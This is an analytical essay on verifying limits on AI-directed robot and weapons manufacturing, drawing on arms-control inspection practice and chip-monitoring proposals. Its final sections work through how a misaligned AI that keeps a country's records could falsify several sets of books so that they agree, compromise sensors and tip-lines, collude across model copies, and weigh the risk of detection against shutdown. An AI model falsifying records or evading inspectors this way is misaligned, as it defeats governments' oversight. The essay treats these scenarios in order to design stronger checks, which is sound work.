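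A list updated every six months is still useful if the stock grows 41% between updates, since other governments can allow for the growth. If the stock doubled every month, it would grow 64-fold between updates and the list would be worthless. No industry has come close to that rate, which would need something like the tiny self-copying machines that Forethought describes.

The middle rows of the table are more realistic. Denain and Rivière collected cases in which war suddenly raised demand, and found that American tank output in the Second World War grew about 4.5-fold a year, doubling every five and a half months. Fighter aircraft output doubled every eight months. Human managers and workers achieved this growth in converted car plants. These figures are for output, and a stock that starts from almost nothing can grow even faster at first.

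The right interval between declarations follows from the doubling time:

interval = doubling time × log₂(1 + growth allowed)

If governments want the stock to grow by no more than 10% between declarations, the interval can be at most about 0.14 of the doubling time, because log₂(1.1) is about 0.14. A stock that doubles every year would need a new declaration every 50 days, and one that doubles every six months would need one every 25 days. With monthly doubling, the interval would be four days, so reporting would have to be nearly continuous.

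### Notice periods and factory construction

Arms-control deadlines look quite different beside the time it takes to build or convert a factory:

| Length of time | Inspections and reports | Factories |
|---|---|---|
| One to five days | notice before inspectors arrive: 32 hours for New START, 36 for CFE, up to five days for a chemical challenge inspection | the declared plant makes 274 robots a day |
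| One month | IAEA goal for detecting a theft of highly enriched uranium | the declared plant makes about 8,300 robots |
| Six to twelve months | New START and CFE declarations, yearly IAEA stocktaking | refitting an American car plant, or building a new factory in China |
| Two years or more | | building a new factory in most Western countries |
| About 7 to 20 years | average gap between visits to one site: 7 years under CFE, 20 for chemical plants | |

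The IAEA was still using the one-month goal in July 2025, when it reminded Iran of the goal in a letter (IAEA, 2025). That goal would be short enough for robot factories, at least at first, and so would the notice periods. A company cannot, in 36 hours, hide a production line that covers 14 football pitches, though smaller equipment is easier to move. *Foshan opens China's highest producing humanoid robot production line* (Qiu, 2026) reports that a line for 10,000 humanoids a year, which opened in Foshan in March 2026, uses movable workstations.

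The main problem is the long gap between visits. If inspectors choose 15% of sites at random each year, as under CFE, the chance that they visit a particular plant during a six-month refit is about 8%. At the chemical inspectors' rate, it is about 2.5%. For a 90% chance, they would need to make four to five random visits a year to each plant. IAEA inspectors average a little over two visits per site a year, which would give about a two-in-three chance.

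Governments could also get earlier warning by requiring companies to declare a factory when they decide to build it, as the IAEA's modified Code 3.1 does for nuclear plants. In China this would give inspectors six to twelve months' notice of a new plant. The requirement would cost almost nothing, but it would not reveal undeclared plants.

### How many inspectors would it take?

Nuclear Engineering International reported that IAEA inspectors spent more than 14,000 days at over 1,300 facilities and other locations in 2023. That is about 11 days per site. The IAEA reported similar figures for 2024. The agency also relies heavily on equipment. In 2025 it maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, checked more than 24,000 seals and bought over 2,800 satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

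The United States alone has roughly 300,000 factories and workshops. Inspecting each for 11 days a year would take 3.3 million days, or about 15,000 inspectors working 220 days each. The IAEA's field work in 2023 would have occupied only about 64 such inspectors full time.

Inspecting only the largest 1% of plants would cut the number of inspectors needed to 150. But a company could then stay below the threshold by splitting its production. If the rule covered plants of 100,000 square feet or more, a company could make 100,000 humanoids a year in twelve smaller ones. If the number of plants doubled every year, the number of inspectors would also have to grow, from 150 to 4,800 in five years.

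Inspecting 3,000 plants would be affordable. The United States and China owe 45% of the IAEA's budget, or roughly $250 million, according to *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026), an article on the anti-nuclear website nuclear-news. This implies a total budget of about $550 million, or some $430,000 for each site the agency inspects. The true cost per site is lower because the budget also pays for other work, such as nuclear safety. Even at $430,000 each, 3,000 plants would cost about $1.3 billion a year.

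Getting governments to pay may be harder. In June 2026 the IAEA's director warned that the agency would not meet its legal obligations unless it received significant payments soon. The shortfall is reportedly due to late payment by wealthy members, especially the United States and China. Those two countries would probably have most of the robot factories, so an inspectorate funded in a similar way would depend on money from the countries it most needed to inspect.

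### Continuous reporting and checks at parts makers

Robot makers already keep much of the data that inspectors would need. EngineAI says its system gives every component and every finished robot its own identity, and the Beijing pilot line does the same for each of the more than 1,000 parts in a robot. A plant could send inspectors an entry whenever a robot left the line, instead of filing a list twice a year. The plant that makes 100,000 robots a year would send about 274 entries a day. That is far more than the 2,000 or so notices that New START's two members exchanged in a whole year, but a modern database could easily handle it.

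The equipment for continuous reporting would cost little. Companies' main objection would be to revealing their output, suppliers and customers, and they would probably demand the kind of managed access that chemical companies have. An AI system directing production might also control the plant computers that produce the reports, so inspectors would need an independent source to check the reports against.

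Inspectors at the gates of reducer factories could record the serial number and buyer of every reducer that leaves. This is portal monitoring, applied to parts instead of finished weapons. The world makes about 17 million precision reducers of all three types a year, or 47,000 a day. If 50 factories made them, each would ship an average of fewer than 1,000 a day, which workers could scan crate by crate.

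The cost depends mostly on the number of inspectors. The INF Treaty allowed 30 at one plant. If all 30 were there every day, they would spend about 11,000 days a year on site, more than three-quarters of the IAEA's worldwide total for 2023. Monitoring fifty factories this way would take 1,500 inspectors and, at $200,000 each, cost $300 million a year. With scanners and cameras, five inspectors per factory might be enough to keep one on duty around the clock, which would cost about $50 million a year for all fifty. The $300 million estimate is similar to what the Congressional Budget Office expected the United States to pay each year for the 1991 START treaty.

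For that money, inspectors would replace a rough estimate of world output with a nearly exact count. Most of the remaining error would be in where the reducers went afterwards, since many pass through dealers and go into factory arms and other machines. If inspectors could cut the total error to 1%, a hidden plant could still make 16,000 humanoids a year without reliably triggering an alarm. At 0.1%, it could make about 1,600. Inspectors would still miss a plant that cut its own gears unless they also tracked sales of gear-cutting machines, as the UN tracked machine tools in Iraq.

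## Would it be easier to watch the computers that direct production?

A plant that makes 10,000 humanoid robots a year can fit in a warehouse, but its AI has to run on a computer somewhere. Large data centres are much scarcer than factories, and analysts can estimate their size from satellite images of their cooling equipment. Their chips also come from very few companies. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the advanced ones, and ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest patterns on them.

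Baker compared nuclear verification systems in 2023 and concluded that, with the right preparation, rules on AI development need not be harder to verify than the nuclear treaties governments have already managed. Governments would need secure, affordable ways to check what chips are doing without exposing secrets, and an early inspection system, even an incomplete one, that they could expand quickly. But Baker was considering the development of new AI on thousands of specialised chips. Directing a factory means using an existing AI, which takes far less computing.

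### How many chips does a factory's AI need?

Creating a model, called training, can occupy thousands of chips for months, while running the finished model, called inference, can take a handful. Language models write in tokens, fragments of about three-quarters of a word. The Chinese company DeepSeek published figures in early 2025 that imply about 1,000 tokens a second for each of its Nvidia H800 chips, which are close relatives of the H100. If a plant needed 100 AI agents for scheduling, purchasing and engineering, each writing 50 tokens a second day and night, together they would write 5,000 tokens a second, which would take about five chips.

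| What the AI directs | Agents | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| One plant | 100 | 5 |
| One plant that needs ten times as many agents | 1,000 | 50 |
| Forty plants | 4,000 | 200 |
| All American manufacturing, with one agent per worker | about 12.5 million | about 625,000 |

These figures could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. Larger models need more chips, better software reduces the number, and an AI that watched every worker's camera would need several times more. Even so, the servers needed to direct one plant would fit in a cupboard. Eight such chips draw about 10 kW, so even 50 would add only about 70 kW to the load of a factory that might use 10 MW. Directing a whole country's manufacturing might take a little over half the computing power of Colossus 2, the largest American data centre in Epoch AI's comparison.

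The servers could be in the plant or in a rented rack in another country. Humanoid robots also carry their own computers, because they have to correct their balance many times a second and a distant data centre would respond too slowly.

Even very strict limits on AI chips would leave room for AI to direct production. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of AI that far surpasses humans. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations and required approval for those above 10²². Nobody could keep chips with more total computing power than 16 H100s outside monitored sites.

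Sixteen H100s running at half their top speed would need about two years to finish a banned training run, so the cap would slow cheating. By the estimate above, the same chips could run 320 agents, enough for three plants. The draft deliberately lets people keep using existing AI, and even a treaty this strict would barely limit AI-directed production.

### Would the chips show what they were directing?

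An inspector may know that a data centre is busy without knowing what it is doing. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report from Oxford University's Martin School, consider AI's use harder to regulate than its development. The same request can be legitimate from one user and harmful from another, as when defenders and attackers both ask an AI to find weaknesses in software. An order for 40 milling machines looks the same whether the machines are going to a declared factory or a hidden one.

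Several proposed methods are meant to distinguish training from inference, which would not help here because directing a plant is inference. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest limiting how much data can flow in and out of groups of, say, 128 chips. Chips that train a model together have to exchange enormous amounts of data, while a model's written answers are tiny, so the limit would block large training runs and allow inference. A plant's 5,000 tokens a second come to roughly 160 kilobits a second, less than a video call.

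To learn what an AI is directing, somebody has to examine what it writes. Harack and colleagues describe a way to do this without showing a rival the text. The data centre records every exchange and gives the inspectors a cryptographic commitment to each one, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the record. The inspectors then choose some exchanges at random, and software that both sides have approved checks them in a neutral data centre and reports only whether they broke a rule. New START's warhead checks followed the same order, with the inspected side making its declaration before the inspectors chose what to check.

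Suppose an AI runs forty declared plants and a hidden forty-first, and each generates the same number of exchanges. A random sample of about 120 exchanges would have a 95% chance of including at least one about the hidden plant. The software would still have to recognise that exchange, perhaps by comparing delivery addresses with the list of declared plants, and the AI might disguise the order.

The method also fails if the AI runs on computers that nobody is watching. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, inside a few well-guarded data centres. That could work for a company's newest models. But developers have already published the weights of many capable models, and anyone with a few chips can run them.

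### What the proposals borrow from arms control

Scher and Thiergart would have inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras, as IAEA inspectors do with nuclear material. MIRI's *Summary* of their report compares the visits to inspections under START. Both texts recommend tracking chips over searching for secret data centres, because several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could train a model together.

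A server might also check a chip's location by sending it a signal and timing the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means the chip is within about 1,000 km. A delayed reply can make the chip seem farther away, but not closer. However, a skilled attacker might extract the secret key that identifies the chip and use it to reply from another device.

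Finding undeclared chips requires a balance like the one for robot gearboxes. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes that chip makers hand over their production and sales records, which auditors would compare with the chips in declared projects. According to the article, this should give a confident count. But if the world has 20 million chips as powerful as an H100, and the auditors' figure has a standard deviation of 1%, they could reliably detect only gaps larger than about 658,000 chips. That is slightly more than the estimated number needed to direct all American manufacturing.

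Item accounting, with each chip's serial number recorded at the factory, would be far more accurate for new chips. For the millions already sold, governments would first have to find out where they are.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways to check how a country uses its chips. Each resembles something that inspectors or intelligence agencies already do:

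| Method | How it would work | Nearest arms-control equivalent | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features in the chip | The chip keeps a secure log of its work | IAEA seals and unattended detectors | Insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Separate devices copy the data passing between chips | Portal monitoring | The strongest versions need new hardware |
| Sensors | Meters compare total use with the declared work | Material accountancy | Unsolved technical problems |
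| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations | "Societal verification" | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | UN interviews with Iraqi scientists | Some people lie well |
| Intelligence | Spy agencies collect evidence | Tips to the IAEA | Other countries cannot easily check it |

Baker and colleagues think each method could eventually verify compliance on its own, and that together the methods would cover one another's gaps. They consider the chip and sensor methods open to evasion until research advances. That leaves the three methods that depend on people, which automation would weaken most.

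They also restrict their analysis to uses of thousands of chips over several months. Sensors could miss smaller uses. If a data centre had 10,000 chips and its meters could check the declared work with a standard deviation of 1%, inspectors could reliably detect undeclared work only when it occupied at least about 329 chips, enough to direct some 65 plants.

Time is another constraint. Harack and colleagues estimate that separate monitoring devices might be ready after several months of concentrated work. New security features inside chips would take several years to spread. Other countries would also have to destroy a finished chip to confirm that it had no hidden functions.

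### Inspectors inside the AI companies

AI Frontiers argues that an agreement to slow AI development does not have to wait for this technology. Under its proposal, Whole-Lab Inspection, American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could read internal messages, work logs and code, see which jobs used the most computing power, and question staff, but could not change anything. AI systems would help them search the records. Inspectors could check, for example, that nobody was letting AI start training runs on its own authority.

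The article's main precedent is the inspections in which Russians and Americans counted warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades. But those inspectors saw very little, while Whole-Lab Inspection would show a rival almost everything a company knew. The inspections in Iraq after 1991 are a closer precedent for such wide access, but the eavesdropping scandal there gives governments a reason to refuse it.

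The article replies that the secrets are not safe anyway, because employees change jobs and publish research, and governments can bribe staff or hack networks. This weakens the secrecy objection for AI companies, although a government that expects some theft may still refuse to hand over the rest. It weakens the objection much less for a factory that makes weapons.

The proposal covers companies that develop AI, not manufacturers that use it, but a government could apply the same method to its own manufacturers. Inspectors with access to a company's purchase orders, supplier contracts and AI logs would be well placed to notice a forty-first plant.

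### Robots and weapons are harder to check than data centres

Harack and colleagues think governments cannot verify rules on computing in data centres today but would be able to after five years of serious effort. For AI-enabled weapons, they rate verification as "very limited" today and only "limited" after the same five years.

They considered four ways to check a weapon, and each has a serious weakness:

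- Inspectors could confirm that the AI has no control over the trigger. This would expose the weapon's design, and a remote AI could still send the order to fire.
- The owner could show that the onboard computer is too weak for full autonomy. The computer could be upgraded later.
- The owner could prove that an approved model is installed, then replace it in a software update after the inspectors leave.
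- The weapon could log its actions for later analysis. A long mission might produce more data than it can store.

The obstacles are mostly political. An army that let a rival examine its drones closely enough to settle these questions would also show the rival how to defeat them. Harack and colleagues focused on weapons because secrecy matters most there, and they acknowledge that civilian devices may allow easier methods. A warehouse robot contains fewer secrets than a missile, but once it had a military use, its owner could refuse to open it on the same grounds. That is also when inspectors would most want to see it.

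### Who would do the inspecting?

*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) examines 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015, using a database kept by the Alva Myrdal Centre, a disarmament research centre at Uppsala University in Sweden. In treaties between two countries, the countries inspected each other under 95% of the mechanisms. In treaties with more members, international organisations did the inspecting under 47.4% of them. Organisations also used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as countries that inspected each other. All ten promises not to interfere with satellites and other national sensors, and all seven bans on hiding weapons from them, came from two-country treaties.

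The pattern makes sense, since two countries can inspect each other but a hundred cannot easily arrange thousands of mutual visits. But the ratios rest on few cases. With 99 mechanisms in total, the 4.9% can represent at most four mechanisms. The data also show which methods governments chose, not which ones caught cheats.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new inspectorate for a future AI treaty. A worldwide monitoring network would collect data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing. Inspectors would visit the largest sites routinely, and others when the data looked odd or a member asked. Unusual computing activity would also trigger a challenge inspection automatically, so no government would have to accuse another. The automatic trigger is sensible because members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have never requested a challenge inspection.

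Automatic triggers would need a very low false-alarm rate. Suppose the network tested 5,000 data centres every month and wrongly flagged 1% of them each time. That would trigger 600 needless inspections a year, two and a half times as many as chemical weapons inspectors carried out at industrial sites each year before the pandemic.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues themselves raise three objections, one of which is staffing. International inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior AI engineers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Governments could afford to compete, at least for a small team. A hundred inspectors at $1 million each would cost $100 million a year, less than a fifth of the IAEA's budget.

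The speed of AI progress is a harder problem. The chemical inspection rules of 1997 still mostly work, but AI abilities change every 6 to 24 months. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would let the treaty's governing council, initially just the United States and China, revise the training limits. Rules for factories would need the same flexibility, because better software would keep reducing the number of chips a plant needs.

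The third objection is that AI chips are dual use, whereas the nerve agent sarin has no civilian use. The difference is smaller than this suggests, because the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules also cover ingredients of plastics and inks. Similar schedules would still be harder to draw up for AI, because the same chip can help design a medicine or a weapon.

Secrecy remains the main objection from governments and companies. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong argues that modern cryptography can already prove to outsiders that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. Harack and colleagues agree in principle, but they found that the most rigorous proofs are too slow for everyday use and that only a weaker method, in which the chip signs a statement about its work, is fast enough.

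An inspectorate would also depend on governments to act on its findings. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, notes that the IAEA cannot punish anyone, and that Russia blocked stronger UN action against Syria over chemical weapons. The same could happen if inspectors found a hidden robot factory in a country with a veto or a powerful ally.

### Government support since July 2026

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They wanted the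 means to slow development, not an immediate slowdown, mainly because they feared AI systems that design their successors faster than people can follow. They did not ask for ways to verify what happens in factories.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the next day that he had discussed with White House officials the need to pace AI (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). In September the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed a system for China and the United States to alert each other to AI incidents. The proposal left out controls on chip exports (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). A week later the two presidents had agreed to set up a regular dialogue and an incident channel (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

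An incident channel would resemble New START's notices without its inspections. A government could report a problem that it knows about and is willing to admit, but the other side would have no way to check. The UN's scientific advisers made the same distinction in *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), where they wrote that developers' reports do not remove the need for outside oversight.

In November, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should take part in major military decisions involving AI, but neither government explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Checking such a promise would mean finding out who or what controls a weapon. Harack and colleagues consider rules of this kind the hardest to verify.

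Researchers from both countries are working on the technical side. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) divide the possible methods into oversight, mathematical proof and infrastructure, and say the methods vary in maturity and need more testing. In *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, Asia Society expects the talks to take at least one to two years and to produce several overlapping arrangements rather than a single arms-control treaty. It also notes that China has no agency with clear authority to evaluate the risks of advanced AI, so American inspectors might have no obvious counterpart.

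New treaties with independent inspection have become rare. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues) uses the Alva Myrdal Centre's database to classify 128 agreements signed between 1817 and 2021. Nearly 40% had no oversight. Governments concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and only two in the 2010s. One of those two, New START, has expired.

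## What if the AI keeps the records?

Arms-control treaties hold a government responsible for what happens on its territory and assume that it knows about it. In August 2004, South Korea reported that scientists had enriched uranium with lasers in 2000 without the government's knowledge (IAEA 2004). If so, the government had sent inspectors false declarations in good faith. A government could do the same if a misaligned AI ran its country's factories and kept their records.

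The scientists made only 200 milligrams of uranium, with an average of about 10% uranium-235, according to Arms Control Today's *IAEA: Seoul's Nuclear Sins in Past*. A significant quantity contains more than a million times as much uranium-235. The government said that only the head of the research institute had authorised the work, and the Nautilus Institute's *South Korea's Nuclear Mis-Adventures* likewise describes scientists who hid it from their superiors until it was about to come out. But 14 government scientists had taken part, and a diplomat in Vienna thought senior officials had probably known. South Korea had also turned down more than one IAEA request to visit its laser facilities, according to Arms Control Today's *IAEA Probes Seoul's Nuclear Program*.

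In an older experiment, South Korean scientists separated 0.7 grams of plutonium in 1982. IAEA inspectors found plutonium particles in the laboratory in 1997 and again in 2003, but the government did not admit the experiment until March 2004, and it said no records existed. If senior officials really did not know about the experiment, the inspectors had evidence of the violation seven years before the government did.

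The scientists could leave their work out of the national accounts but did not write the rest, whereas an AI that directs production might write nearly all of the accounts.

### Which checks depend on the AI's records?

Nuclear inspectors already assume that a plant's operator may lie, which is why they weigh and sample material themselves. Each of the main verification tools combines records with something physical:

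| Tool | Records an AI might write | Physical check | What the check leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material accountancy | stocks, deliveries, shipments | inspectors' own measurements | material at places not in the books |
| Seals and cameras | opening times, stored pictures | the seal itself | events that software removes before anyone looks |
| Images from above | the list of declared sites | buildings, vehicles, heat | what happens indoors |
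| Missile inspections | identifiers, warhead numbers | warheads counted by eye | bases not on the list |
| Portal monitoring | shipping papers | the size of each load | products that never leave |

The physical checks would work as well against an AI as against a dishonest manager. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) points out that traditional verification relies on measurements that outside experts can confirm. One of its examples is the neutron detector that inspectors used under the INF Treaty. The banned SS-20 missile carried three warheads and the permitted SS-25 carried one, so they gave off different patterns of neutrons regardless of what was written in the shipping papers.

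Seals are useful for the same reason. In June 2026 the IAEA's director said that his inspectors' first task on returning to Iran's bombed sites would be to check whether their seals were intact and whether any material was missing (Kelly (2026), in *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*). An intact seal would give them some evidence even after a year with no reliable records.

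Fujimoto and Benz say nobody has a comparable measurement for AI systems. Researchers can examine the inside of a model, but their methods cannot yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. Inspectors could therefore establish that a company has 9,000 robots, but not what the AI directing them is trying to do.

Even a count can miss robots if inspectors work only from the AI's records. Suppose the records list 10,000 robots in a warehouse, but 200 of them are missing. By the IAEA's sampling formula, inspectors who pick 115 entries at random and look for those robots have a 90% chance of finding that at least one is missing. But this check would never reveal a robot that the AI had left out of the records. For that, inspectors have to pick robots on the warehouse floor and look for them in the records. Financial auditors check in both directions, but neither check finds robots in a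 building that nobody visits.

Inspectors also need to choose the robots without help from the plant's computers. A printed table of random numbers or dice would do.

### When one AI writes several sets of books

Comparing one party's records with another's works because a liar would need accomplices to falsify both, but an AI might not need any. Suppose a false delivery has to get past three record-keepers, at the supplier, the plant and the ministry, and each would catch it nine times out of ten. If they work independently, all three will miss it one time in a thousand. If a single AI keeps all three sets of records and falsifies the delivery in each, the records will agree and comparing them will reveal nothing.

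Even a small chance that one AI controls all three sets of records can account for most of the risk of missing the false delivery. If that chance is 5%, the overall chance of missing the delivery is about 5.1%. Adding a fourth record-keeper of the same kind would lower it only to about 5.0%. Making sure that one of the three works without the AI would lower it to about 0.6%, because that record-keeper would miss the delivery at most 10% of the time even if the AI controlled the other two.

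The three offices might also use separate copies of one company's model. Nobody knows whether copies with the same hidden goal would cooperate without communicating, so a government would be unwise to treat them as three independent checks.

Sensors have a similar problem. A camera or radiation detector records something physical, but the reading then passes through software, a network and a database. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) lists abilities the agency wants help developing, including quickly spotting breaches of its unattended equipment and assessing how new technology might make that equipment vulnerable. Plant operators are interested in AI too. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) describes an international project in which participants worked through a mock case of AI monitoring a nuclear power plant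 in real time. If an operator's AI and the inspectors' instruments shared a network, the instruments would lose much of their value as a check.

### How the IAEA uses AI itself

The IAEA has strong reasons to automate. According to an IAEA bulletin, it has about 275 inspectors who regularly work in the field. Xinhua reported that they made nearly 3,000 visits in 191 states in 2025. The agency has five surveillance cameras for every inspector.

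In January 2025 the IAEA invited 30 outside experts to a workshop on AI. The summary, *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, explains that AI already helps staff find relevant public information and review camera footage, but that it cannot replace inspectors and analysts or recommend conclusions about a state. A year later the agency made AI one of its six strategic initiatives. It is also building a "data lake", a single store for information that it now keeps in separate systems, and wants software to help plan random inspections.

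Inspectors at European nuclear plants used to look through about 700 events in six months of video. Software from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre picks out 11 for them to examine and still finds everything that matters, according to the centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026). *Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance* (Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues, 2026) explains how the software works. A general vision model, already trained by its makers on other images, turns each picture into data, which a much smaller program uses to sort the pictures into relevant and irrelevant. Inspectors train a separate sorter for each camera by labelling examples.

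This looks like a sensible use of AI, because the software does one narrow job and inspectors tested it before relying on it. But nobody now gives the 689 events it dismissed the same attention. If ten of those were dismissed wrongly, inspectors who checked 142 at random would have a 90% chance of finding at least one mistake. Checking those and the 11 flagged events would take about a fifth of the old workload. If only one event was dismissed wrongly, they would have to check 620 to have the same chance of finding it, which would save almost no work. For rare events, they could instead move a container in front of the camera and see whether the software flags it.

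The data lake carries a bigger risk. Keeping swab results, satellite images and trade records in one place makes an analyst more likely to notice when they conflict, but it also means that a single intruder or faulty AI tool could affect all of them. The agency keeps a secure network with no connection to outside systems, which protects it from a factory's AI but not from a flaw in an AI model that the agency had installed there itself.

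### Does AI help hiders more than seekers?

Allison and Herzog, two political scientists, built a mathematical model of this question, which they published in September 2025 in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*. They imagine states that try to build nuclear bombs secretly, and give the hiders and the detectors a score each. The hiders start at 20 and the detectors at 50, because experts agree that detectors are now ahead. The chance of catching a secret programme depends on the gap between the scores:

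gap = hiders' score − detectors' score

chance of detection = 0.1 + 0.9 ÷ (1 + e^(0.4 × gap))

When the detectors are ten points ahead, they catch 98% of programmes. When the scores are equal they catch 55%, and when the hiders are ten points ahead, 12%. Detection never falls below 10%, since there is always some chance of a lucky find. (At one point the article prints the formula with a sign reversed, so that better hiding makes detection easier. Its results fit the version above.)

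The hiders' score grows smoothly towards a ceiling of 120, because even a perfect design needs uranium and machinery. The detectors' score rises in jumps, because governments tend to invest after a crisis. In the ordinary case, the detectors gain 5 points in year three and 4 in year seven. In what Allison and Herzog call a "moonshot", they gain 12, 10 and 10 points in years one, three and six, and their tools become more precise.

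Finally, the model needs a rate at which states try. Allison and Herzog assume that ten technically advanced states each have a 0.5% chance a year of starting a secret programme, which makes one attempt every 20 years. In a second version, up to four times as many states try once hiding looks easy. The table gives the chance of at least one undetected programme within ten years:

| Hiders' score at first doubles every | Detectors stay ahead for | Ordinary upgrades | Moonshot | More states tempted | More tempted, with moonshot |
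|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 6.3 years | 16% | under 1% | 16% | under 1% |
| 25 months | 4.4 years | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| 7 months | 1.1 years | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

The lead times are for ordinary upgrades. If AI improves slowly, better detectors almost remove the danger. If it improves very fast, hiders still pull ahead, only about four months later than they would without the moonshot. Allison and Herzog conclude that governments would then do better to restrict access to AI models and to reduce states' reasons for wanting a bomb.

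The model is meant as an aid to thinking, not a forecast, which is right, because its assumptions largely decide the answer. The hiders' ceiling is 120, but the detectors never get above 82, so the hiders always win eventually. Even in the case most favourable to the detectors, the hiders pull ahead after 10.3 years, just outside the ten-year period. More importantly, faster AI speeds up only the hiders. The detectors' upgrades are the same size and arrive in the same years whether AI doubles its abilities every three years or every seven months. But the European camera software suggests that inspectors can benefit from AI between crises too. The model shows what happens if AI helps hiders more than detectors, but it cannot show whether AI will do so.

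The article says at one point that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10% to 15% would halve the risk when AI improves fast. By its own formula, the risk would fall by only about 6%, and halving it would take a minimum of about 55%. However, in the model, detectors get only one chance per programme. If they had a separate 10% chance every year, they would catch a five-year programme 41% of the time.

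All of this concerns people who use AI as a tool. Allison and Herzog explicitly exclude AI systems that pursue their own goals. With such a system, the two scores would no longer be independent, because the same AI might be helping to run the detectors.

### The case that a hidden factory would still come to light

An AI that can alter records still has to put machines somewhere and supply them with power. A factory that draws 10 MW all year uses about 88 million kilowatt-hours, and if the local substation delivers 50 MW, the factory takes one-fifth of its output. The utility's billing records might be false, but an electrician with a portable meter can measure the current in a cable. Reducers, steel and drones also have to travel by road, where people who do not work for the AI can see them.

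Those people are a second safeguard. Tens of thousands of people worked on the Soviet biological weapons programme and it stayed secret for years, but they were under orders to keep quiet. Drivers, electricians and fire inspectors whom an AI had deceived would have no such orders. If 50 outsiders dealt with a hidden plant in a year and each had a 2% chance of noticing something odd and reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 64%. But the report would have to reach a person. If an AI answers the hotline or sorts the complaints, the government could lose this safeguard without noticing.

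Several separate systems help if they fail for different reasons. Baker and colleagues base their six proposed methods for AI chips on this principle. For a factory, a government might compare a satellite image, an electrician's reading and a hand count. A mistake in the plant's software would not affect any of the three.

A government would also gain from letting foreigners inspect its own plants, because they would bring their own instruments and analysts, and perhaps AI from another company. In arms control, governments normally accept inspections in exchange for inspecting somebody else. Here the inspected government would also learn something about its own plants, as South Korea's might have in 1997 if the inspectors had followed up on the particles faster.

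This approach has two problems. A rival might use the visits to spy, as American intelligence did in Iraq. And a state that was cheating deliberately could blame its AI when inspectors caught it. The doubts about South Korea's explanation show how hard it would be to settle whether such a claim was true. The best test is probably what the government does next. South Korea at first denied the experiments and delayed access to its laser laboratories, which an innocent government would have had little reason to do.

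It is less clear whether people could keep up with the AI. In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that overseeing superintelligent systems will probably require superhuman mental work, and that relying on untrusted AI to do it would be very risky. This objection is serious for judging an AI's research or code, but weaker for monitoring physical buildup, because people can count machines without understanding the plan behind them. However, they would need help deciding where to look, and untrusted AI would do the most damage in that role.

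### What would deter an AI?

The IAEA's stated mission is to deter the spread of nuclear weapons "through the risk of early detection". A government that expects to be caught has to consider sanctions, its reputation, its allies and perhaps air strikes. None of these falls directly on an AI. A trade embargo would hurt the people of the country whose factories the AI was misusing, and a misaligned AI might not care about those people.

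Economists describe deterrence as a calculation, in which an actor weighs the gain from breaking a rule against the chance of being caught and the severity of the punishment. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, apply this to AI systems, such as one that might do better by submitting a persuasive wrong answer than an honest one. For an AI considering a secret buildup, a simple version would be:

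the AI is deterred if p > 1 − W ÷ V

Here p is the chance that the AI is caught in time, V is how much it values success, and W is how much it values what it will get if it behaves. The formula assumes that a caught AI gets nothing, because its developers shut it down or retrain it.

If an AI values success at 100, its present situation at 60 and being caught at zero, a 40% chance of being caught is enough to deter it. If it expects its developers to replace it next year anyway, its present situation may be worth close to zero to it, and only near-certain detection will work. Harsher punishment would not help much, since there may be nothing worse to threaten than shutting it down. An AI that cares only about some result in the world might not even mind being shut down, if it expected its successor to pursue the same result.

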